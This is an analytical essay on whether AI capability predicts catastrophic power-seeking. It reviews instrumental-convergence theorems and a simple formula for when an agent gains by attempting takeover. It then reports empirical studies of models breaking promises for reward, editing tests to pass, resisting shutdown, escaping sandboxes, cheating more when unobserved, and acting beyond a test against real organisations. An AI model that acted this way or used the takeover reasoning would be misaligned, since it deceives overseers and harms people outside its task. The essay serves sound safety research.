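Taylor's definition may be more useful as a measure of power-seeking than of intelligence. If two assistants do equally good work but one also collects passwords it has no use for yet, they would get the same score on a capability index, but the one that collects passwords would score higher on Taylor's measure. A system that could seize a power grid but has never shown any inclination to would score low on Taylor's measure, even if it would seize the grid as soon as someone told it to.

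## From seeking some power to causing a catastrophe

An agent that collects a few spare passwords is seeking power, but not enough to overthrow humanity. Premise 4 is that the power a system would seek is enough to cause a catastrophe. Defending this premise requires explaining how much power an agent would want and what it would do to people to get it.

### A ladder of three claims

Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together under the name of instrumental convergence. Each is stronger than the one before:

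- Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would improve an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

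Thorstad's bank example shows the gap between the first two claims. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is a much stronger claim. Hardly anyone tries to rule the world, partly because they would fail, but also because most people find the prospect unappealing. Anyone arguing for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit has to show that AI agents would be willing to disempower humanity to gain power.

Developers could deploy misaligned agents, as a common argument says they will, without causing a catastrophe. An agent is misaligned if its goals aren't the ones people want it to have, so an agent that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but threatens nobody. Thorstad describes two kinds of misalignment that would be serious enough. An agent might give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or it might value something else so much that it could outweigh that harm.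 For example, if an agent counts disempowering humanity as −1,000 and each paperclip as 1, it would accept disempowering humanity in exchange for 1,001 paperclips. It would not if paperclips could never be worth more than 500 to it in total.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, imagines an AI that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, which rejected it on moral grounds. Thorstad also points out that known cases of AI systems learning the wrong goal are much milder. In one, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys and ignore the chests.

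This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the small failures as proof of large ones. But GPT-4o's answer is evidence of moral understanding, not of motivation, and an agent in a game about keys couldn't have caused a catastrophe whatever its goals were.

### Avoiding shutdown and disempowering people

Thorstad accuses Turner and colleagues of "premise shifting", which means arguing for a different claim from the one they need. Their theorems are about avoiding shutdown. A tendency to avoid shutdown would explain why we couldn't turn off an agent that was already trying to disempower humanity, but not why it was trying to. Their conjecture that patient agents would gather resources at others' expense comes closer to the claim they need, but they don't prove it.

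One argument for the conjecture is that an agent needs resources to keep its options open, and people might use those resources to close options off. Thorstad, following Gallow, replies that disempowering people could also close off options, because it may leave the agent with fewer others to interact with. Omohundro's chess robot, for instance, would lose its human opponents. And even an agent that values its options may not value them enough to cause a catastrophe.

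The theorems are about power only in the sense of the ability to achieve goals. An agent that wants to save whales seeks this kind of power by getting into a good position to save them. We can't tell whether seeking such power will harm anyone until we know what the agent wants and how it plans to get it.

Thorstad is right about what the theorems prove. The gap between seeking some power and causing a catastrophe would matter less if there were a separate argument that agents would take large risks, or do great harm, to gain power.

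### When agents would choose more power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney asks what we could predict about an agent if we knew almost nothing about its goals. The agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome. Each plan gives it a lottery, meaning a probability for every outcome, and it has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

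Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and that its utilities are drawn at random. The draw must treat all outcomes alike, rule out no range of utilities in advance, and almost never produce an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. Power is then a weakly convergent goal if an agent choosing between two positions is at least as likely to take the more powerful one as the other, strictly convergent if it is more likely to, and absolutely convergent if it is certain to.

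| What the more powerful position offers | How the random agent chooses |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other position offers, and more | More likely to take it |
| A range that extends beyond the other's in every direction | Certain to take it |
| A copy of the other's range with the outcomes relabelled, and more | At least as likely to take it |
| A range that extends beyond such a copy in every direction | More likely to take it |

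Survival fits the first row if a living agent can always do nothing and get the same result as if it were dead. Money and energy come close to fitting the second, since they help with almost any goal. The results also imply that some agents would give something up or take a risk to reach the more powerful position.

But few real choices fit any of the rows, because most actions open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which of the two a random agent will favour.

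The proof uses an example with four outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out one outcome, and the other three become equally likely. In the second, it can pick a favourite, which then has a one-in-two chance, while the others have a one-in-six chance each. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0 gets an expected value of 1 from the first position, by ruling out the fourth outcome, and 5/6 from the second. An agent that values only one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 gets 1/3 from the first position and 1/2 from the second. Which position an agent will choose therefore depends on how many of the outcomes it would be satisfied with.

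Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, would be useful to both agents, and nearly absolute power would be almost as useful. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is a better guide to the behaviour of agents that have a good chance of gaining this much power. It may be little help in predicting how agents behave in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people have rivals and seeking power is risky.

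Tarsney describes several ways an agent that valued power and had superhuman abilities could cause a catastrophe. If it gained power, people might be left with no control over their future. It might use its power for a terrible final goal, such as turning the solar system into paperclips. Or its best route to power might be to kill or enslave people who could threaten it.

None of these follows from the definition of power, though. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would accept any toppings one of them suggested. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't give way.

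### Why opportunity matters as much as skill

A simple calculation, which isn't in Tarsney's paper, shows how an agent's situation affects its choice. Suppose the best possible outcome is worth 1 to an agent and the worst is worth 0. Its present prospects are worth u. It could try to seize nearly absolute power, which would bring it close to 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. If q is its chance of success, it does better to try when:

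q > u

Suppose two copies of one model both have prospects worth 0.2. One runs on a sealed test machine, where q is one in a million, and the other manages a company's servers, where q is 0.3. Only the copy with the servers gains by trying.

Greater skill raises q, but it can also raise u, because a skilled agent gets more of what it wants by ordinary means. If an upgrade raises q from 0.2 to 0.4 and u from 0.1 to 0.5, the agent had reason to attempt a takeover before the upgrade but has none afterwards. This offers little reassurance as q approaches 1, because then the agent has reason to attempt a takeover unless it is already almost perfectly satisfied.

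So premise 4 is most plausible for a system so far ahead of everyone else that it would almost certainly win. Its lead depends partly on its rivals. If ten companies each release an equally capable system, each system gets the same general capability score as it would have alone, but is less likely to end up in sole control unless the systems work together. The chance of success also depends on what access developers give a system, how quickly people would notice an attempt to take power, and whether they would defer to the system, none of which a general score measures.

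### Taking resources from places the agent doesn't care about

An older model gives premise 4 its most direct formal support because it covers taking resources, not only staying switched on. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) divide the universe into regions, one of which could be where people live. At each step, the agent assigns its resources to regions and acts in each one. Some actions use up resources, and others produce more. The agent has a separate utility function for each region and picks the plan with the highest total utility at the end.

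They call a plan for a region a "cheap lunch" if it returns everything the agent puts in and at some point yields something extra. Solar panels are a rough example, since they take energy to make but later pay it back. Suppose a cheap lunch in our region would supply what the agent needs for a better plan elsewhere. Let A be the best total it can achieve elsewhere without our resources, B the total it can achieve with them, and C the most that its utility for our region could vary. Then every optimal plan takes resources from our region if:

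B > A + C

If A is 100 and B is 130, an agent will take from our region if it doesn't care about the region (C is 0) or cares only a little (C is 10). If C is 40, the theorem doesn't determine whether the agent will.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a universe made of bits. The agent wants as many 1s as possible, and it values some regions more than others. It can burn any bit, which permanently scrambles it and releases one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a bit. Suppose we have arranged the four bits in our region as 1010, and another region contains four 0s. If the agent cares only about the other region, it burns all four of our bits and turns the four 0s into 1s. If it cares five times as much about our region, it burns bits elsewhere and turns our 1010 into 1111, which is still bad for us if we wanted 1010.

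Under this model, a powerful AI would trade with people only if trade brought it more than force did. If trade would bring it 10 units and fighting would bring 8 after losses, it would trade. If it became so much stronger that seizing everything would bring 50, it would stop trading. Plentiful resources in space would not protect us, because the AI could take those and ours too. Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimate that a square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and that the living matter on it holds about 100 million joules on average. The AI would leave us alone only if taking this energy used up more resources than it gained.

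This supports premise 4 better than the shutdown theorems do, and it gives capability a clear role, because a stronger agent can take resources with less effort. But the theorem guarantees only that the agent takes something, and a single solar panel in an empty desert would be enough to satisfy it.

Thorstad's 2024 paper similarly objects that moving some resources from one region to another is normal and often right, so a further argument is needed to show that the agent in the model would take enough to disempower humanity. Thorstad adds that the weight on our region is an input to the model, and designers could make it large. They could also have the agent estimate the probability that people would judge a plan morally non-catastrophic, then multiply the plan's value by the square of that probability. A plan worth 100 with a probability of 0.1 would then count as 1, and one worth 50 with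 a probability of 0.99 as about 49.

The change from 1010 to 1111 shows why a large weight may not be enough. The weight protects us only if the agent values the things in our region that we value. The penalty for catastrophic plans is more promising but has a related weakness, because a capable agent might find plans that its estimate wrongly rates as harmless.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that, unlike in their model, real regions aren't independent and no real system could find the best plan in the whole universe. They also note that their agent stands outside its environment, which makes self-preservation awkward to model. They conclude that developers should either avoid building powerful maximisers or give them goals that capture what people want.

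### Catastrophe under a fixed objective

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to measure, in bits of information, how hard it would be to write down such a goal. In their model, a designer has preferences too complex to write out in full, so the agent maximises an approximation called a proxy. The proxy is consequentialist, meaning it scores outcomes and not the actions that led to them, and the designer fixes it before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns exactly how the environment works and chooses the plan with the highest expected proxy score.

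In this model, an untrained agent is fairly safe. A humanoid robot running a random program, for example, falls over and lies there. A superintelligent robot with a random goal, however, might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. Marklund and colleagues set a safety threshold between the values of these two outcomes and call anything below it catastrophic.

They prove that a proxy that keeps the agent above the threshold must contain at least this much information about what the designer wants:

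bits ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is the best chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent has of bringing about any one outcome it aims for. D is larger when the threshold is further above what the agent would achieve with an arbitrary goal. To see where 1/p comes from, imagine the proxy as a list of outcomes, best first. The agent goes down the list until it reaches an outcome it can achieve. If only one outcome in a million is achievable, it will pass about a million entries, and the designer has to make sure all of them are safe.

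If the threshold is 0.5 and an arbitrary goal achieves about 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the designer then needs at least 290 megabytes of information, which isn't much for a modern AI company. Marklund and colleagues expect the true requirement to be prohibitive. They suggest that one outcome might take terabytes to specify and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. But D measures how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome, not to describe one in full. With the same threshold, D reaches a terabyte only if an arbitrary goal achieves about 2^(−16 trillion). Nobody has measured p or D for the real world.

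The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one outcome is terrible learns nothing about any other. A second version lets the agent generalise within groups of outcomes that all have the same value, but not between groups. Marklund and colleagues doubt that this generalisation would help much, because they expect similar outcomes to be about equally achievable. That expectation seems wrong for broad groups. An agent that runs an electricity grid may be unable to produce one exact ten-year record of the grid's operation, but it could almost always find some way to keep the power on. A defender could reply that this group mixes safe outcomes with unsafe ones, since the power could stay on while the agent did something terrible elsewhere.

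Their own example also concerns an electricity grid. A coding agent earns reward for keeping outages rare and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen when sensors detect danger and shut down part of the system, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger these shutdowns. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. This could cause a catastrophic blackout.

This agent causes the damage with access that its owner gave it, without trying to control anyone or avoid being switched off. So the theorem supports a link between capability and catastrophe that doesn't depend on premises 1 to 3, because the agent needs only a flawed objective and the skill to exploit it.

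However, the link doesn't clearly extend to current systems. Marklund and colleagues write that their results apply to any objective that modern AI development produces. But developers usually stop training early and deploy a model with fixed weights, and the researchers acknowledge that such a model isn't explicitly optimising the objective. It might behave as if it were, and they leave to future work the question of when such a model would be safe.

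### How much capability is too much

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer can provide, there is some proxy that, if optimised weakly enough, leads the agent to do better than it would by acting in ignorance. This requires only that some of the best uninformed plans sometimes turn out better than others. The agent balances its proxy score against a penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour. Developers of language models often use a similar penalty to keep a model close to its pretrained version during reinforcement learning.

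Some optimisation is therefore useful, but too much is catastrophic under the conditions of the earlier theorem. Neither result shows where the turning point is. "Capability" here means how thoroughly an agent optimises a fixed proxy, which a general score doesn't measure. A model could get a high score mainly from what it learned in pretraining, while a strong penalty kept it from optimising its proxy very far.

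The size of the harm needs a measure of its own. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose one with two reference points. The baseline value is what people would have if nobody deployed the agent. The orthogonal value is what they would have if the world followed a simple course unrelated to their preferences. For any degree of catastrophe η between 0 and 1, an agent's performance V is catastrophic to that degree if:

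V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

In one of their examples, the baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so a result of 3.9 is catastrophic to degree 0.5. A robot that knocks over a vase produces a result only slightly below the baseline.

Marklund and colleagues' larger example is the building game Minecraft. A player has spent years on a city and could bring in an AI to help finish it. If every block became random, the city would be gone, and the value of that outcome is roughly the orthogonal value. A malicious agent could do worse, for example by rebuilding the city as giant spiders if the player is terrified of them. Marklund and colleagues are more concerned with agents that pursue some unrelated goal and destroy the city as a side effect.

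Like universal intelligence, the orthogonal value depends on the choice of programming language. In a contrived language, the ideal city could be the simplest state, but Marklund and colleagues dismiss such languages as pathological.

Under the definition, the degree of catastrophe depends on where people deploy an agent and what they already have there. The definition doesn't imply that capable agents cause catastrophes.

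## What tests of AI models show

If premise 3 is right, models with higher general scores should also be more inclined to seek power, or at least to seek reward. Researchers can test this by comparing stages of one model's training, many models at one time, or a company's successive releases. None of these comparisons isolates capability, because a more capable model has nearly always had different training.

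### Pleasing the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Axel Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied a model at four stages of a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run aimed to make the model more capable and included no safety training.

To change what the model believes about its grader, they train two copies of it, each on thousands of invented memos, news articles and style guides. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. Both copies then write code. If the model tries to satisfy its grader, each copy will lean towards the style the grader prefers in that copy's documents.

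Stating the preferences in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model may recognize that it is being tested. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between the grader and the users as a test and wrote the code in the users' style.

Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other points of coding style, and also set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model favoured the grader more at later stages of training. Results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between users and OpenAI's leadership, or between either of them and the EU law, so the model hadn't simply become more responsive to everything it read. The shift towards the grader was clear on short programming problems, but the evidence was mixed on longer exercises, which are closer to what AI agents do at work.

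Another experiment made the model choose between honesty and finishing its task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then decide whether to break that promise to complete a coding job. One copy of the model believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy believed the reverse.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
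|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief that the grader rewards finishing multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about two at the early stage and by about 68 at the late stage. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

The late-stage model broke its promise about as often before it read any of the documents as it did after learning that the grader rewards finishing. Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed its behavior much more. A model like this one is honest when it thinks honesty earns reward, which could give a developer some comfort, but it may not stay honest once it thinks nobody is grading it.

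Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on flawed coding tasks, where the models learned to pass by editing the tests that checked their code. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, beliefs about the grader shifted coding style by 33 percentage points before this training and by 86 after it. For Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. Each comparison uses two versions of the same model, so a big difference in general capability is an unlikely explanation for the increase, and what the training rewarded seems to matter more.

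The evidence of a rise during ordinary training comes from a single run, and vigji's test of an open model found no such rise. Training on false documents might also change a model in unintended ways, though that wouldn't easily explain why the effect grew from stage to stage. None of these tasks offered the model lasting resources or control, so they measure reward-seeking rather than power-seeking.

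### Resisting shutdown

Turner and colleagues' theorem is partly about staying switched on. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested whether language models try to stay on. The models worked through a series of questions, and partway through they learned that asking for the next one would run a script that shut them down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still managed to answer later questions.

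They infer from the results that some leading models may sometimes resist being switched off, and that developers could find this hard to eliminate. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* replies that most of the results for twelve of the models might well count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also distinguishes the claim that some systems resist in some situations from the claim that future systems will resist when doing so would lead to an existential catastrophe. The models in the experiment could gain little more by resisting than the chance to finish their questions, so the results are mainly relevant to the first claim.

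Counting only successful resistance also makes it hard to compare models by capability, because a model that tries to avoid shutdown and fails is counted the same as one that never tries. Suppose two models each try 20% of the time, but the stronger one succeeds in 90% of its attempts and the weaker one in 30%. The experiment would record resistance rates of 18% and 6%, although they are equally likely to try. A test of premise 3 should count all attempts, whether or not they succeed.

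A test should also look at the model's motive, as far as possible. A model that skips the shutdown script may be protecting itself, or it may be finishing the job its user asked for. For Omohundro's chess robot, protecting itself is part of doing its job, but a model whose only goal is to answer the questions it was given has no reason to resist shutdown once it has answered them.

### Correlations across many models

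In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared the capability and safety scores of 26 chat models, ranging from a tiny version of Qwen-1.5 to Mixtral 8x22B. They combined twelve benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation in the models' results on them. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking by this score matched their rankings on various safety benchmarks.

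| Benchmark | What it tests | Rank correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| MACHIAVELLI, power score | Seeking power in text-based adventure games | −0.46 |
| Sycophancy | Repeating back the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |

A higher safety score always means safer behaviour here, so a negative correlation with capability means that more capable models tended to behave worse. More capable models were better at recognising what is right but more inclined to flatter users and seek power in games. Someone who measured only moral knowledge would have concluded that capability makes models safer. Ren and colleagues tentatively distinguish benchmarks of moral knowledge from benchmarks of propensity, but warn against relying on such distinctions without measuring.

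The power score supports premise 3 more directly than any of Højmark's experiments, but the support is modest. A rank correlation of −0.46 leaves about four-fifths of the variation in the rankings unexplained. It also doesn't measure how much the models differ. If five models took 100, 101, 102, 103 and 104 steps towards power, in order of capability, the correlation would be perfect even though the differences were trivial. In fact, Ren and colleagues saw few major changes in MACHIAVELLI scores from one model to another.

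Skill could also explain part of the correlation. A very weak model may lose track of the story and choose almost at random, so it gains little power whatever its inclinations. Premise 3 is about models that can play the game properly, which the smallest models in the sample probably couldn't do in 2024.

The link with training compute, which the EU's AI Act uses as its threshold, was weaker still. A related measure of harm in the same games had a correlation of −0.50 with capability and −0.32 with compute.

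PropensityBench, published the following year, found a correlation of about 0.10 between quality and safety. That is close to zero and, if anything, means that higher-quality models were slightly safer, the opposite of the earlier result. The two studies needn't conflict, because they cover different models and kinds of misbehaviour. But if general capability reliably produced a tendency, it should show up in both.

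### Whether models fail consistently

A takeover would require many steps, and a system would have to pursue the same end through all of them. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, examined whether models' errors show that sort of consistency. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model's error can be divided into bias, which is consistent, and variance, which is not. If the right answer to a multiple-choice question is A and a model picks C every time, all its error is bias. If its answers vary among the four options, much of its error is variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

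Researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain this, because a model's longer attempts at the same question were also less consistent than its shorter ones, though about equally accurate. When asked about its own disconnection, Claude Sonnet 4 responded differently in almost every attempt.

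Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest questions tended to be less consistent, although that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the size of these models increased, their ability to identify where to go improved faster than their ability to get there reliably.

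The paper concludes that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, the failures are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, real systems may be becoming less like the optimal agents in the theorems, at least on hard tasks.

However, error-incoherence measures the share of a model's error that comes from variance, not the amount of variance. Suppose a small model's squared bias and variance are both 20, while a large model's are 2 and 8. The large model is less erratic because its variance is lower, but its incoherence is 80% rather than 50% because its consistent errors have shrunk even more.

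The tasks also had known right answers, and Hägele and colleagues think the models' training objectives matched what people wanted fairly well. They worry that when the objective is badly specified, consistent error will come to dominate as models improve. Højmark's promise-breaking model is a possible example, since at the late stage it broke its word in 87% of attempts. Hägele and colleagues' questions about AI safety test only how models answer, not whether they would seek power if they had the chance.

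### Models that became more capable and better behaved

The clearest evidence against premise 3 comes from Anthropic's 2026 releases. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a test in which models had an opportunity to go beyond the limits set for them. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios. Mythos 5.2, released five months later, did so in 3.1%, and Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3%.

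Capability rose over the same period. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 is better than the older model at finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that it solved two open problems in black hole physics and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse.

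METR (2026), an outside evaluator, also judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results people can verify. It based this judgement mainly on one test of AI research skill and on information from Anthropic.

So a dangerous tendency fell by a factor of more than twelve while general capability went up. This shows that a developer can make a tendency much weaker, at least as its own tests measure it, without giving up capability. It doesn't show that capability makes models better behaved, because Anthropic also changed the models' training. The result contradicts premise 3 if the premise means that the tendency rises whatever developers do. But neither this result nor Højmark's run without safety training contradicts the premise if it means only that the tendency rises when developers do nothing about it.

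A single test can also mislead. When Mythos 5 came out in June, Anthropic described its level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8, a less capable model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, then tested its hacking skills. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model's actions went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations.

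The June assessment may have been accurate for the situations it covered. A model can behave well in nearly all situations but badly when it has a hard target, useful skills and an open connection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Mythos 5.1, rated the risk from misalignment as low rather than very low, citing uncertainty after such incidents.

### Models that suspect a test

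Another possible explanation for the improvement in Mythos 5.2 is that it behaved better because it suspected it was being tested, in which case it may behave worse when it doesn't suspect a test. Pogorelec reports that it voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in the real world harder to predict.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an online critique, discusses Anthropic's own figures from automated audits. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge then scored each transcript. The readings linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The main complaint is that Anthropic barely estimates how this awareness changes the model's behaviour,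 or even whether it makes the model look better or worse.

A rough calculation shows how much suspicion would be needed to explain the improvement. Suppose Mythos 5.2 never goes out of bounds when it suspects a test, and otherwise does so with probability b. If it suspects a test in a share s of the scenarios, then:

measured rate = (1 − s) × b

With a measured rate of 3.1% and s at 43%, b is about 5.4%, still far below Mythos 5's rate of 39%. For b to be 39%, the model would have to suspect a test about 92% of the time. That is possible, because the 43% comes from a different set of tests, and a scenario that tempts a model to break the rules may look much more like a test than an ordinary audit does.

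A more direct approach is to tell the model about the test and see what changes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
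| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model cheated about 40% less often than the older one without the line mentioning a test, and about 87% less often with it. The newer model therefore improved even when nobody mentioned a test, but an evaluator whose test is obvious could greatly overestimate the improvement.

The post describes these results as very tentative, and they come from one task. On a wider benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. But some of its apparently honest solutions included false descriptions of its own code. It also exploited weaknesses in an ordinary programming task that nobody had designed as a trap.

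Test-awareness also makes it harder to compare the Mythos results with Højmark's. A model that does what it thinks its grader wants will do well on a test of good behaviour if it recognises the test, so a falling rate of misbehaviour could be a sign of rising reward-seeking. A model that had really improved would behave differently from a reward-seeking one when confident that nobody was grading it, but evaluators find that condition hard to arrange. Højmark's method of changing a model's beliefs through training might create this condition, though it may stop working if future models can tell that a belief was planted.

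### Tests of ability and tests of tendency

The UK institute set out to measure Mythos 5's abilities and also learned something about its tendencies. In a test of ability, evaluators try to get the model's best performance, so they give it good tools, clear instructions and sometimes fewer safeguards. In a test of tendency, they let the model choose how to act, ideally in a situation it treats as real.

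Tests of a model's tendencies and tests of its dangerous abilities can both make it look safer than it is if it detects signs that it is being tested. It may behave better than usual in the first kind of test and use less than its full ability in the second.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) assesses capability and misalignment separately. It argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The limitations it lists include that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

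### Which version of the conclusion each result supports

The weakest version of the conclusion is that a general capability score indicates an upper limit on the harm a system can do. Most of these results don't bear on this claim because it is about ability. The Mythos releases are consistent with the claim, since skill at finding vulnerabilities improved along with general capability, but they can't prove it.

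Højmark's results give some support to ranking systems by expected harm, since later stages of o3 were more willing to deceive a supervisor for reward. Ren's correlation for power-seeking gives a little more support, and PropensityBench gives none. The rate of out-of-bounds behaviour fell from 39% in Mythos 5 to 3.1% in Mythos 5.2. This counts against such a ranking unless Mythos 5.2 can do more than 12.6 times as much damage each time, which would make its expected harm from this behaviour higher.

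Anthropic made a similar judgement about an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, which showed what the company called "a striking leap" in benchmark scores over its predecessor. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of part of the model's system card, Anthropic considered it the best-aligned model it had released, by a significant margin, but also the one that probably posed the greatest risk from misalignment. The model misbehaved less often, but because it was more capable, it could do more harm when it did. This supports ranking risk by capability without relying on premise 3, because the estimated risk rose even though the tendency to misbehave fell.

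None of the results supports the strongest version of the claim, that a high capability score is enough to make a system dangerous regardless of its training. The shutdown experiment found resistance in some models, but its results for twelve of them may be evidence against the claim. *The Hot Mess of AI* suggests that capable models often fail without pursuing any stable goal. Redwood's training more than doubled gpt-oss-120b's sensitivity to its grader, and Anthropic's newer models went out of bounds far less often than Mythos 5. Training can therefore greatly strengthen or weaken a model's tendencies.
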